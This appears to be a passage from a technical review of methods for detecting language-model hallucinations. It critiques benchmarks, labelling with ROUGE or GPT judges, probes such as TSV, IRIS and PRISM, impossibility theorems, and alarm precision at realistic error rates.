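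SAPLMA's score on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B also differs between studies. It was 0.66 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test and 0.90 in Lee and colleagues' test. This gap is about as large as the fall in CCS's score when Park and colleagues switched models, even though the probe, model and dataset have the same names in both studies of SAPLMA. Lee and colleagues had about five answers per question, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu had two. If Lee and colleagues split the data by answer instead of by question, their probe could have trained on some of the questions it was tested on, which might have raised its score.

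Hussain and Kantarcioglu's paper is also inconsistent in places. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table of results includes 0.78 for variance across answers and 0.39 for a supervised probe called PRISM. Their probe's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. They treat a detector as suspect if it beats the text-only control by less than 0.05, yet they accept their probe's lead of 0.04 on TruthfulQA as real.

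They also say that most detectors fail regardless of the model's design or size. But they ran only three supervised probes and SelfCheckGPT on all twelve models, and tested the label-free hidden-state methods on one. They mention a re-run with "corrected official code", but they describe HaloScope as a measure of reconstruction error, which doesn't match the method Du and colleagues published. The text-only control result is valuable, but the low scores are weak evidence about the original detectors.

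### Did the tested models write the answers?

None of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's twelve models wrote the answers in HaluBench or RAGTruth, yet the paper treats both as live-generation datasets, on which good results should be more convincing.

*Lynx* (2024) introduced HaluBench, a collection of about 15,000 answers. Two-thirds come from HaluEval, the dataset on which the text-only control scored 0.98. Most of the rest are either unaltered reference answers or versions that GPT-4o changed to contradict the source text.

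RAGTruth is more realistic because language models wrote its answers in the ordinary way and people then marked the unsupported passages. But none of its answers come from the twelve models. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and other researchers later added answers from Llama 3 8B, according to *LUMINA* (2025).

If Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the published answers, both tests were teacher-forced. They could instead have had each model write new answers, but the published labels would not apply to those.

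Both datasets also use the source-based sense of "hallucination". Niu and colleagues count a true statement as a hallucination if the source doesn't contain it, such as the name of a local officer that the model supplied from memory. *Lynx* treats factual accuracy as out of scope, so a wrong answer that agrees with the source counts as faithful. A detector that responds to falsehood could therefore score badly on both datasets even if it works as intended.

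### Are supplied false statements too easy?

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got almost the same results. With LLaMA2-7b, SAPLMA's average accuracy at the best layer was 82.8%, compared with 83.0% in the original. However, they object to the test sentences. Azaria and Mitchell made most of the false ones by replacing part of a true sentence with a random alternative, which produced statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", a mistake a language model would rarely make. The sentences also follow fixed templates, and the test doesn't check whether the model has learned the fact.

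Two methods have been proposed for building harder tests. The first puts every alternative from the dataset into the sentence and uses the tested model to compute each version's perplexity, which is lower for text the model finds more probable. False versions with lower perplexity are more likely to be included in the test. The method drops a fact if the true version is not among the most probable candidates. With 50 candidates and a 10% cut-off, for example, the true version would have to be in the top five.

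This makes the false statements more plausible and removes facts that the model probably hasn't learned. It may also make the test harder than detecting errors in ordinary use, because Cheang and colleagues found that errors caused by a lack of information are easier to detect than others.

In the second method, researchers ask the model questions from an existing dataset and use the model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues report that the earlier findings only partly held up, and that probes still had difficulty with text the model had written.

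Azaria and Mitchell also trained their classifier on the hidden states of BERT, a smaller language model, and Servedio and colleagues repeated this test. On the original sentences, average accuracy was about 54% both times, so a classifier trained on other topics couldn't reliably identify the false ones from their wording. On the statements that OPT-6.7b had written, the repeated test gave an AUROC of 0.61 with BERT and 0.77 with OPT's own last layer, so OPT's hidden states contained some information that BERT's did not.

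### Can a detector succeed by recognising the task?

RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and writing a description of a business from structured data. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 69% of the business descriptions but in about 30% of the responses for the other two tasks. A detector could therefore score well by recognising which responses are business descriptions.

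*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors with a rule that labels every business description a hallucination and every other answer correct. On answers by LLaMA-2-7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 or 0.75 for ReDeEP, depending on the version. ReDeEP is based on attention and on how much the feed-forward layers change the model's predictions.

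The rule's score is easy to reproduce. Their results imply that the test had 150 answers for each task, of which 123 descriptions, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries contained hallucinations. The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54%) and 27 of the 224 correct answers (12%). Counting ties as half, a yes-or-no rule has

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{\text{share of false answers flagged} - \text{share of true answers flagged}}{2}$$

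which is 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71.

One version of ReDeEP scored 0.40 on the descriptions, 0.64 on the questions and 0.58 on the summaries, all well below its pooled score of 0.73. Pooling raises the score because the task with the most hallucinations also tends to get the highest suspicion scores. In the study by Yeats and colleagues, differences between subjects lowered the pooled score instead.

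A detector can easily learn this shortcut from hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe that perfectly identified the business descriptions from the last token's hidden state. Based on the published counts for all six original models together, the task rule would have an AUROC of 0.68. A supervised probe trained on all three tasks should match that, yet SAPLMA scored only 0.46 on RAGTruth in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test. That score is hard to explain if they used the full mixture of tasks, but they may have used only one task or a small sample.

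The shortcut does not help on other data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and SAPLMA 0.55.

ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but researchers still have to choose its settings. On the Dolly dataset, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. HaloScope's scores could also fall on a different dataset because it needs labelled answers to choose its layer and directions, but Dubanowska and colleagues didn't test it.

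### How do researchers decide which answers are true?

A live-generation test needs a way to mark thousands of new answers. People can do this, but it is slow, so most studies use a program that compares each answer with a reference answer. Du and Park and their colleagues used BLEURT, which is trained to judge similarity of meaning. Many others use ROUGE-L, which counts the words that the two texts share in the same order. If the answer has $n$ words, the reference has $m$, and the longest shared sequence has $c$, then

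$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

A common rule marks an answer as false if its word-overlap score against the reference answer is below 0.3. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If the reference is "Riyadh" and the model answers "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Riyadh", the score is 2/(7 + 1) = 0.25, so the rule marks a correct answer as false. With a one-word reference, it marks every correct answer of six words or more as false. If the reference were the full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" would score 12/14 = 0.86 and be marked as true.

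Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared two ways of judging whether an answer is right: ROUGE and a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Three people marked 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions. When ROUGE marked an answer as false, the human markers agreed 40% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures probably overstate how often each method is wrong on ordinary answers.

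They then scored the same detectors with both sets of labels. The table gives the AUROC on NQ-Open. Effective rank measures how many directions the hidden states occupy.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
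| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| LLM-Check hidden score | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Effective rank was the best detector for both models with ROUGE labels, but with GPT-4o-mini's labels the best was semantic entropy, which doesn't use hidden states. Perplexity's score with Mistral fell the most when the labels changed, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues describe this as a 45.9% drop, but they divided by the lower score, and the drop is 31% of the original score.

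The labels also change how much a detector seems to vary. With ROUGE labels, EigenScore's results for Mistral ranged from 0.775 to 0.873 across three datasets, but with GPT-4o-mini labels they ranged only from 0.648 to 0.669. Averaged over the datasets, EigenScore did better for Mistral than for Llama with ROUGE labels, but worse with GPT-4o-mini labels.

Better labels don't always reduce the variation, though. The gap between the two models' average scores for perplexity grew from 2 points to 15 when GPT-4o-mini marked the answers.

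The study didn't test BLEURT, so these results don't transfer directly to it. But CCS's best score on SciQ disappeared when Park and colleagues relabelled the answers with GPT-4o, which suggests that BLEURT can cause similar problems. Measures that compare meanings aren't necessarily better than those that count words. Of five automatic measures that Janiak and colleagues compared with GPT-4o-mini's labels, ROUGE, which counts matching words, matched the labels best. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* tested hallucination metrics on 37 models and found that the metrics often disagree with human judgments.

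### Do marking errors raise or lower a score?

Random marking errors bring every detector's score closer to 0.5. Let $p$ be the share of answers marked false that really are false, and $r$ the share of answers marked true that really are true. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (p + r - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct labels}} - 0.5)$$

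Suppose a detector would have an AUROC of 0.80 with perfect labels. If $p$ is 0.74 and $r$ is 0.95, its measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.30 = 0.71. The detector would therefore score differently on two datasets with different rates of marking error, even if it worked equally well on both.

ROUGE tends to wrongly mark long answers as false, which can inflate the measured performance of any detector that gives long answers high suspicion scores. Janiak and colleagues found that the correlation between EigenScore and answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Longer answers have more ways to differ from one another, which may be why their hidden states are more scattered.

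Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the facts, also raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.85 to 0.96.

Answer length still helps detect hallucinations when GPT-4o-mini grades the answers. The next table gives the average AUROC on three datasets, using those grades and prompts that each contain five example answers.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
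| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

EigenScore did no better than the best length measure for either model, and semantic entropy was only about 2 points ahead. False answers therefore tend to be longer, and ROUGE scoring is only part of the reason. Another possible reason is that Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, and a polite refusal is often longer than a name or a date.

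A detector that relies on answer length can be useful, but it will probably stop working if the prompt or the model changes that length. Including example answers in the prompt to show the expected format reduced the difference between EigenScore's average results under the two sets of labels from 8 points to 1 with Llama, and from 16 points to 7 with Mistral.

### Does the variation disappear in a standard test?

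*OpenHalDet* is designed to remove many of these differences. It runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly with four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model writes its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labels each one as correct, hallucinated or refused. Refusals are left out.

In the benchmark, how well a detector worked still depended on the model and the task. Access to hidden states raised the best achievable results but didn't reliably improve performance. These findings are good evidence that inconsistent testing isn't the only cause of the variation. However, the benchmark can't show how stable every original method is, because its versions of HaloScope and MIND use more labels than the published ones. A shared marking program can also make the same kind of mistake on every dataset.

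### What does a fair comparison need?

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared existing benchmarks with a list of properties that a good one should have, and none had them all. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and linear probes, and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to tune it. Together with the problems above, this suggests the following controls:

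- The tested model writes the answers, and no reference answer appears in its prompt.
- All answers to the same question go into either the training set or the test set.
- Simple baselines use only the answer's text, its length, the type of task, or the question. The last of these matters because, as *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues, detectors can score well from the question alone.
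- A supervised probe reads the same hidden states, at the same tokens and layers, as the unsupervised detectors.
- People check a sample of the labels, including long answers, and the researchers state how they count refusals.
- Results appear for each task and model separately, with margins of error, as well as in a pooled score.
- The researchers reproduce a published result with their version of each detector before they run it on new data, and report every use of labels.

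## How much do a few labels or a different prompt help?

If truth is hard to find in hidden states because other features are more prominent, a few labelled answers could help a detector find it. Changing the hidden states to make truth more prominent could also help. Park and colleagues' detector does both, so it is hard to tell which one produces its good results.

### What is the Truthfulness Separator Vector?

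The Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV) is a vector added to the model's hidden states partway through the layers, so all the later layers work on the changed states. Cluster normalisation and the comparison with altered copies instead adjust numbers that the model has already computed.

For LLaMA-3.1-8b on TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues add the vector after layer 9 of 32. They do this only once the answer is complete, when the software runs the question and answer through the model to check them, so the answer itself doesn't change. The step is a simple addition:

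$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

The vector $v$ is the same for every token and every answer, and $\lambda$, which they set to 5, controls its strength. After the final layer, the software takes the last token's hidden state, scales it to length 1, and compares the result $r$ with two prototypes. These are vectors $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$, also of length 1, that represent a typical true answer and a typical false one:

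$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\mu_T^\top r}}{e^{\kappa\,\mu_T^\top r} + e^{\kappa\,\mu_F^\top r}}$$

If $\kappa = 10$, an answer with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the true prototype and 0.1 to the false one gets a 0.88 probability of being true.

Training has four steps:

1. Label 32 answers from TruthfulQA, or 64 from any of the other datasets, and start with a random vector and random prototypes.
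2. For 20 rounds, adjust $v$ so that the labelled answers get high probabilities for their correct labels. In each round, also move each prototype slightly towards the average $r$ of its own group.
3. Use the trained vector to give pseudo-labels to the unlabelled answers.
4. Keep the 128 most confident pseudo-labels, add them to the labelled answers and train for another 20 rounds.

The third step uses optimal transport to choose the pseudo-labels that best fit the predicted probabilities while keeping the share of "false" labels equal to the share of false answers in the labelled set. Suppose half of the labelled answers are false, and four unlabelled answers have predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being false. A cut-off of 0.5 would mark all four as false, but optimal transport marks only the first two. Of the 128 pseudo-labels that Park and colleagues kept, 95% were correct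 on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA.

### How well does it work?

The table compares TSV with HaloScope and SAPLMA in Park and colleagues' main tests. The numbers are AUROC percentages.

| Dataset | Model | HaloScope | SAPLMA, all labels | TSV, 32 or 64 labels | TSV, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | LLaMA | 70.6 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 81.3 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
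| TriviaQA | LLaMA | 76.2 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 73.4 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 84.2 |
| SciQ | LLaMA | 76.1 | 77.3 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| SciQ | Qwen | 76.6 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| NQ Open | LLaMA | 62.7 | 62.8 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| NQ Open | Qwen | 65.7 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 76.2 |

With few labels, TSV beat HaloScope in every row and SAPLMA in all but one. Its scores also varied somewhat less, with a range of 13.5 points compared with 18.6 for HaloScope. Labelling all the training answers added only 2.5 points on average.

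TSV needed 132 labels on TruthfulQA, counting the 100 in its validation set. Its lead over HaloScope also depends on the test. When GPT-4o graded LLaMA's TruthfulQA answers, TSV scored 75.1 instead of 84.2, though HaloScope's score fell too. Park and colleagues compared TSV on LLaMA-2-7b-chat with the HaloScope scores published by Du and colleagues. TSV led by 7.8 points on TriviaQA and 2.3 on TruthfulQA.

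A vector trained on TruthfulQA scored 79.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 84.0 for one trained on TriviaQA. The TruthfulQA vector still did better than HaloScope, which used unlabelled TriviaQA answers. But both datasets consist of short general-knowledge questions, and Azizian and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes also transfer between such datasets. Transfer to mathematics or long answers would be a harder test.

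### Did the labels or the vector make the difference?

SAPLMA helps separate the effect of labels from the effect of changing the hidden states, because it is trained on labels but leaves the hidden states unchanged. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA, going from HaloScope to SAPLMA adds 7.6 points, and going from SAPLMA to the fully labelled TSV adds another 7.3. Averaged over all eight rows, the two steps add about 4 and 7 points, so labels account for some of the gain but not most of it.

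The vector probably contributes less than the 7 points, because SAPLMA isn't the best way to read unchanged hidden states. In Lee and colleagues' tests, SAPLMA scored 3 points below a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

The vector is the same for every answer, so any information that distinguishes a true answer from a false one must already be in the model's hidden states at layer 9. The vector can change how the later layers process that information, so that a very simple comparison at the end is enough to separate true answers from false ones.

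Park and colleagues' evidence for misalignment is an experiment in which they trained only the prototypes, without the vector. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was 52.2, compared with 80.9 when they trained the vector on the same 32 labels and left out the pseudo-labels. The published settings alone could produce this gap. Each prototype starts at a random point and moves only 1% of the way towards its group's average in each round, so about 82% of the random starting point remains after 20 rounds ($0.99^{20} = 0.82$). Training the vector can push the answers towards these random prototypes, but without it the detector mostly compares answers with two random directions, and a score near 50 is likely even if the hidden states separate true and false answers fairly well.

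Park and colleagues also used the same training procedure with LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of trainable weights to a model. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA, LoRA scored 83.6, almost as much as TSV, but it needed 3.4 million trainable parameters, while TSV needs about 4,000. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting labels influence the model's later layers, rather than from adding one vector in particular.

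Detection can work well without changing the hidden states. In Lee and colleagues' teacher-forced test, the penalised logistic regression averaged 0.952 on the unchanged hidden states, while the official TSV code scored 0.812 on TruthfulQA, 0.677 on HaluEval and 0.642 on FaithDial. The comparison puts TSV at a disadvantage because it learns from only a few labels and isn't designed for supplied answers. Lee and colleagues also had to adapt its pseudo-labelling for HaluEval and FaithDial.

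### How many labels does a detector need?

Ordinary probes may need fewer labels than they are usually trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and their own probe came close to their best scores on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers, about 15% of the training set. Lee and colleagues found that a probe restricted to three directions beat one that used the whole hidden state when there were 200 labels or fewer, but did worse with 500 or more. A probe with thousands of weights can easily fit accidental patterns in 200 answers, and the restriction makes that harder.

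Adapting a probe to a new dataset takes more labels. Lee and colleagues trained Mistral-7B probes on one dataset and adapted them to another with 500 labelled examples from the new one. The adapted probes averaged an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on the new dataset. A few hundred labels may be enough for one fixed use, but someone who monitors many subjects could need new labels for each.

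Another language model can also supply the labelled examples. In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude to write a true and a false answer to each question. Their detector, PALE, checks whether a new answer's hidden state is closer to those of the true answers or the false ones. On TruthfulQA with Qwen-2.5-7B, PALE scored 83.7 and HaloScope scored 73.4.

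The LLaMA results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues call their model LLaMA-3.1-7B, but Meta never released a 7B model in that series. Their EigenScore results almost exactly match those of Du and colleagues for LLaMA-2-7b-chat on all four datasets. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues report 73.2 for PALE and 70.2 for HaloScope. If the model was LLaMA-2-7b-chat, HaloScope's original score of 78.6 was better than PALE's. On CoQA, PALE scored only 57.9 with this model, well below the 69.8 for perplexity.

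### What if the model is checking the statement?

A hidden state depends on what the model is doing when the state is recorded. While a model reads or writes an answer, it is mainly predicting the next word. If a prompt asks whether a statement is true, the information needed to predict the reply should become more prominent in the hidden state.

The unsupervised method that Srey and colleagues propose, IRIS, uses this idea:

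1. Ask the model to reason about a statement and end with "TRUE" or "FALSE".
2. Record the hidden state at the last token of this reply.
3. Ask the model for the probability that the statement is correct, and use that number as a pseudo-label.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the pseudo-labels from the hidden states.

Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, so training doesn't rely on them fully. The target for each statement is a mixture of the pseudo-label $\tilde{y}$ and the network's current prediction $\hat{y}$:

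$$t = \beta\,\tilde{y} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{y}$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, a pseudo-label of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.4 give a target of 0.80. This keeps the pseudo-label from completely overriding a contradictory pattern that the network has learned.

Srey and colleagues tested IRIS with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and six models' continuations of Wikipedia articles. The table gives accuracy in percent. The method in the last row uses the same hidden states as IRIS but trains on correct labels.

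| Method | True/false sentences | ChatGPT answers | Wikipedia continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, best of four prompts | 87.5 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| CCS | 63.2 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| IRIS | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| SAPLMA (correct labels) | 89.7 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| IRIS's hidden states with correct labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

The last two rows use different hidden states as the network's input. Those from the model's check of the statement gave 2 to 4 points more than those from the statement itself, so changing the task helped a little. Pseudo-labels lowered IRIS's score relative to the last row by about 1 point on the simple sentences but 9 on the Wikipedia continuations.

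On the simple sentences, most of IRIS's success comes from the model's ability to answer the question. Asking the model directly was already 87.5% accurate, far better than CCS. The network trained on the hidden states still corrects some mistakes in the model's replies. For example, the model reasoned correctly that giant anteaters use their legs for walking but then judged the statement that they walk to be false, and the network classified it as true. These corrections matter more for weak models. With a model of half a billion parameters, IRIS was 12 points more accurate than the model's stated confidence.

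The open-domain answers in the ChatGPT data are uninformative. IRIS, SAPLMA and the network with correct labels all had an accuracy of exactly 93.22% on them. They probably gave every answer the same label, which would give high accuracy if nearly all of the answers belonged to one class.

IRIS needs very little data. With 32 unlabelled statements for training, its accuracy on the true/false sentences was still 84.6%. It was 86.3% when Llama wrote the 32 statements itself, half of them meant to be false. (One of the "false" ones gives Google's motto as "Don't be evil", which the company did use for years.)

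The main weakness of IRIS is that its pseudo-labels come from the language model's own judgments. If the model confidently rates a myth as true, the network learns to classify it as true, and mixing in the network's predictions can't correct an error it has learned consistently. This may be why *HalluTracer* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 65.0 to 74.3 for IRIS on TruthfulQA across six models. But the questions may simply have been hard, since two other probe-based methods scored 63.4 and 66.1 with the model for which IRIS scored 65.0.

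The pseudo-labels also depend on the prompt. When Srey and colleagues added "I think the answer is false" to the request for a probability, every answer fell to zero, which left nothing to learn from. A user would notice this failure without labels. IRIS also has to generate a chain of reasoning for every statement, which takes longer than reading the hidden states of a finished answer. Srey and colleagues tested it only on single statements that are clearly true or false.

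### Does a question about truth make hidden states more alike?

An earlier method, PRISM, uses a prompt to help supervised probes work on new subjects. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) puts each statement into a question such as "Does the statement '…' accurately reflect the truth?" and records the last token's hidden state, without needing the model to write an answer.

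They measured how prominent truth was by the share of total variance along the truth direction. On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, this prompt raised the average share from 7% to 15%. A similar prompt also made the truth directions of different topics more alike, raising the average cosine similarity between two topics from 0.46 to 0.79. True and false sentences then separated clearly on all six topics when plotted along the two directions with the most variance.

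This supports the misalignment explanation more directly than the TSV experiments do, because it shows truth becoming more prominent when the model's task changes. It also suggests that a method such as HaloScope, which looks for high-variance directions, might work better with such a prompt. Zhang and colleagues combined the prompt only with supervised probes, so they did not test this.

The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. The mass-mean probe uses only the truth direction. In the first row, the probes were trained on one topic and tested on the others. In the other rows, they were trained on plain sentences and tested on negated ones and on pairs of sentences joined by "and" or "or".

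| Test | SAPLMA | SAPLMA with prompt | Mass-mean | Mass-mean with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 65.6 | 77.4 | 55.7 | 75.2 |
| Negated sentences | 48.6 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 55.5 |
| Joined by "and" | 52.0 | 75.3 | 49.4 | 80.9 |
| Joined by "or" | 50.3 | 53.3 | 50.1 | 55.8 |

The prompt helped a lot on new topics and on statements joined by "and", but hardly at all on statements joined by "or". On negated sentences, it helped SAPLMA much more than the mass-mean probe. The gain was smaller when the model wrote its own answers. On TruthfulQA, the prompt raised SAPLMA's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.72.

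Zhang and colleagues argue that the hidden states contain more information than the model's reply, because comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" was only 62% accurate. However, they classified a statement as true whenever "Yes" was more likely than "No", so a model that tends to answer "Yes" would score badly even if it gave "Yes" a higher probability for true statements than for false ones. A fairer comparison would use labels to choose the cut-off, since the probes learn from labels too.

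The choice of prompt also matters. Ten prompts written by GPT-4o all improved the mass-mean probe's accuracy on new topics, but that accuracy ranged from 69% to 77% depending on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the prompt that puts the largest share of variance along the truth direction, which requires labels. They report a correlation of 0.77 between this share and accuracy, but that figure includes the case with no prompt. The correlation is about 0.56 among the ten prompts alone.

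### Can theory show that labels are necessary?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a particular definition of success, a detector usually can't succeed if it is given only true statements, but always can if it is also given labelled false statements.

The setup starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One world is real, and its set of true statements is $K$. The detector is given the list but not which world is real. Let $G$ be the set of all statements the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

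At each step, the detector receives one more true statement, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether particular statements are in $G$. It then outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if all its guesses after some finite number of steps are correct, even if it never identifies that point.

The first theorem shows that a detector can succeed for every possible $K$ and $G$ if and only if some method could work out which world is real from true statements alone. In 1980, the mathematician Dana Angluin showed which collections of worlds allow this, and few do.

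For a simple example of the difficulty, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world $n$, only the first $n$ statements are true, and in one further world all of them are true. Suppose also that the model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world but the last. The detector sees true statements in order, starting with statement 1. If it never guesses "no hallucination", it fails in the last world. If it guesses this after statement 50, the real world could still be world 50, with the remaining examples only repeating the first 50. The detector must therefore eventually change its guess, but statement 51 can then appear. This can continue with later statements, so the detector may keep changing its guess forever.

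Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the statements are whole numbers and the true ones in world $i$ are the multiples of $i$. They write that no detector exists for this collection, but this seems to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually settles at $i$, which identifies the world. The apparent error doesn't affect the theorem.

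The second theorem covers a detector that receives every possible statement, one at a time, with a correct true/false label. In the proof, the detector checks whether the model can produce each statement labelled false, and reports hallucination if it can produce any of them. In the numbered example, statement 51 would be enough for the detector to report hallucination in world 50, because it is labelled false and the model can produce it.

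The theorem by Karbasi and colleagues does not establish that detectors need labelled errors when they can read hidden states, although the paper concludes that such labels are fundamentally necessary for automated detection. The detector in the theorem learns only which statements the model can produce, so the theorem leaves out any information about truth in the hidden states. CCS also uses the relation between "Yes" and "No" answers, which has no counterpart in the theorem, and HaloScope learns from a mixture of true and false answers instead of true ones alone.

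The theorems and the experiments also define success differently. The theorems concern whether a model ever hallucinates, while the detectors in the experiments rank individual answers and are allowed to make mistakes. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 could be useful even where the first theorem rules out success.

The positive theorem doesn't show that 32 labels are enough, either. Its method looks statements up in a labelled list that eventually includes every statement, so it never has to classify an unlabelled one. If the list wrongly marks even one true statement that the model can produce as false, the method will report hallucination forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

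## Can these detectors be relied on in safety-critical use?

A detector needs more than a steady AUROC to be safe to rely on. A hospital or law firm has to decide what to do with each answer, so someone must choose a threshold in advance and know roughly what share of false answers it will miss and what share of true ones it will flag. Those rates have to hold when users ask about new subjects or when the model changes. The detector also must not systematically miss the most harmful errors, such as a confidently stated wrong dose.

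None of the studies described so far shows a detector that meets all of these demands. The best supervised probes can still be useful for choosing which answers to check more carefully.

### How many of the alarms are right?

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 500 of them are false, and the threshold is low enough for the detector to catch 450 of those. The number of true answers it also flags depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. If both groups follow bell-shaped curves with the same spread, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, *HalluTracer* gives the relation

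$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its average. An AUROC of 0.91 means that $d$ is 1.90. To catch 90% of the false answers, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations below their average, which is only 0.61 above the average for true answers. About 27% of true answers score higher than that.

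| AUROC | False answers caught | True answers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 450 of 500 | 2,560 of 9,500 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 450 of 500 | 5,970 of 9,500 | 7% |

The detector in the second row performs slightly better than HaloScope, which averaged 0.73 in Park and colleagues' main test. A reviewer using such a detector would have to check 64% of all the answers to find the 450 false ones.

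The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If $c$ is the share of false answers the detector catches, $f$ is the share of true answers it flags, and $\pi$ is again the share of answers that are false, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

With an AUROC of 0.91 and the same threshold, a detector's precision would be 77% on a test set in which half the answers are false, but only 3% on one in which 1% are false. Many of the datasets in this field are close to half false, so precision measured on them is a poor estimate of precision in ordinary use.

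*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a real example with a detector unrelated to hallucinations. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets where most cases were positive, but was 18.3% on a third where 10.5% were positive. The formula predicted 17.7%. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes a similar calculation for language models that check whether citations are real. If 2% of citations were fabricated, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's alarms would be correct, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini caught fewer fabrications but raised far fewer false alarms.

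### What if all the scores shift?

The calculation assumes that scores don't shift after the threshold is set, but Yeats and colleagues found that they can shift from one subject to another. The next table shows what happens to the detector with an AUROC of 0.91 if a new subject raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Its AUROC within the new subject remains 0.91 in every row.

| Shift in all scores | False answers caught | False answers missed | True answers flagged | Alarms that are right |
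|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50 | 2,560 | 15% |
| Up half a standard deviation | 481 | 19 | 4,320 | 10% |
| Down half a standard deviation | 391 | 109 | 1,260 | 24% |
| Down one standard deviation | 305 | 195 | 510 | 38% |

The last row shows the most dangerous case. The detector misses almost four times as many false answers, but someone who looked only at its alarms would conclude that it had improved, because it raises far fewer of them and a larger share are correct.

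*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) measured how writing style affects supervised probes on medical questions. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of US medical licensing exams, and had Claude rewrite each in four styles, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. They trained linear probes on the textbook style and tested them on 100 other questions in all four styles. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The last two columns use a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and are derived from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores.

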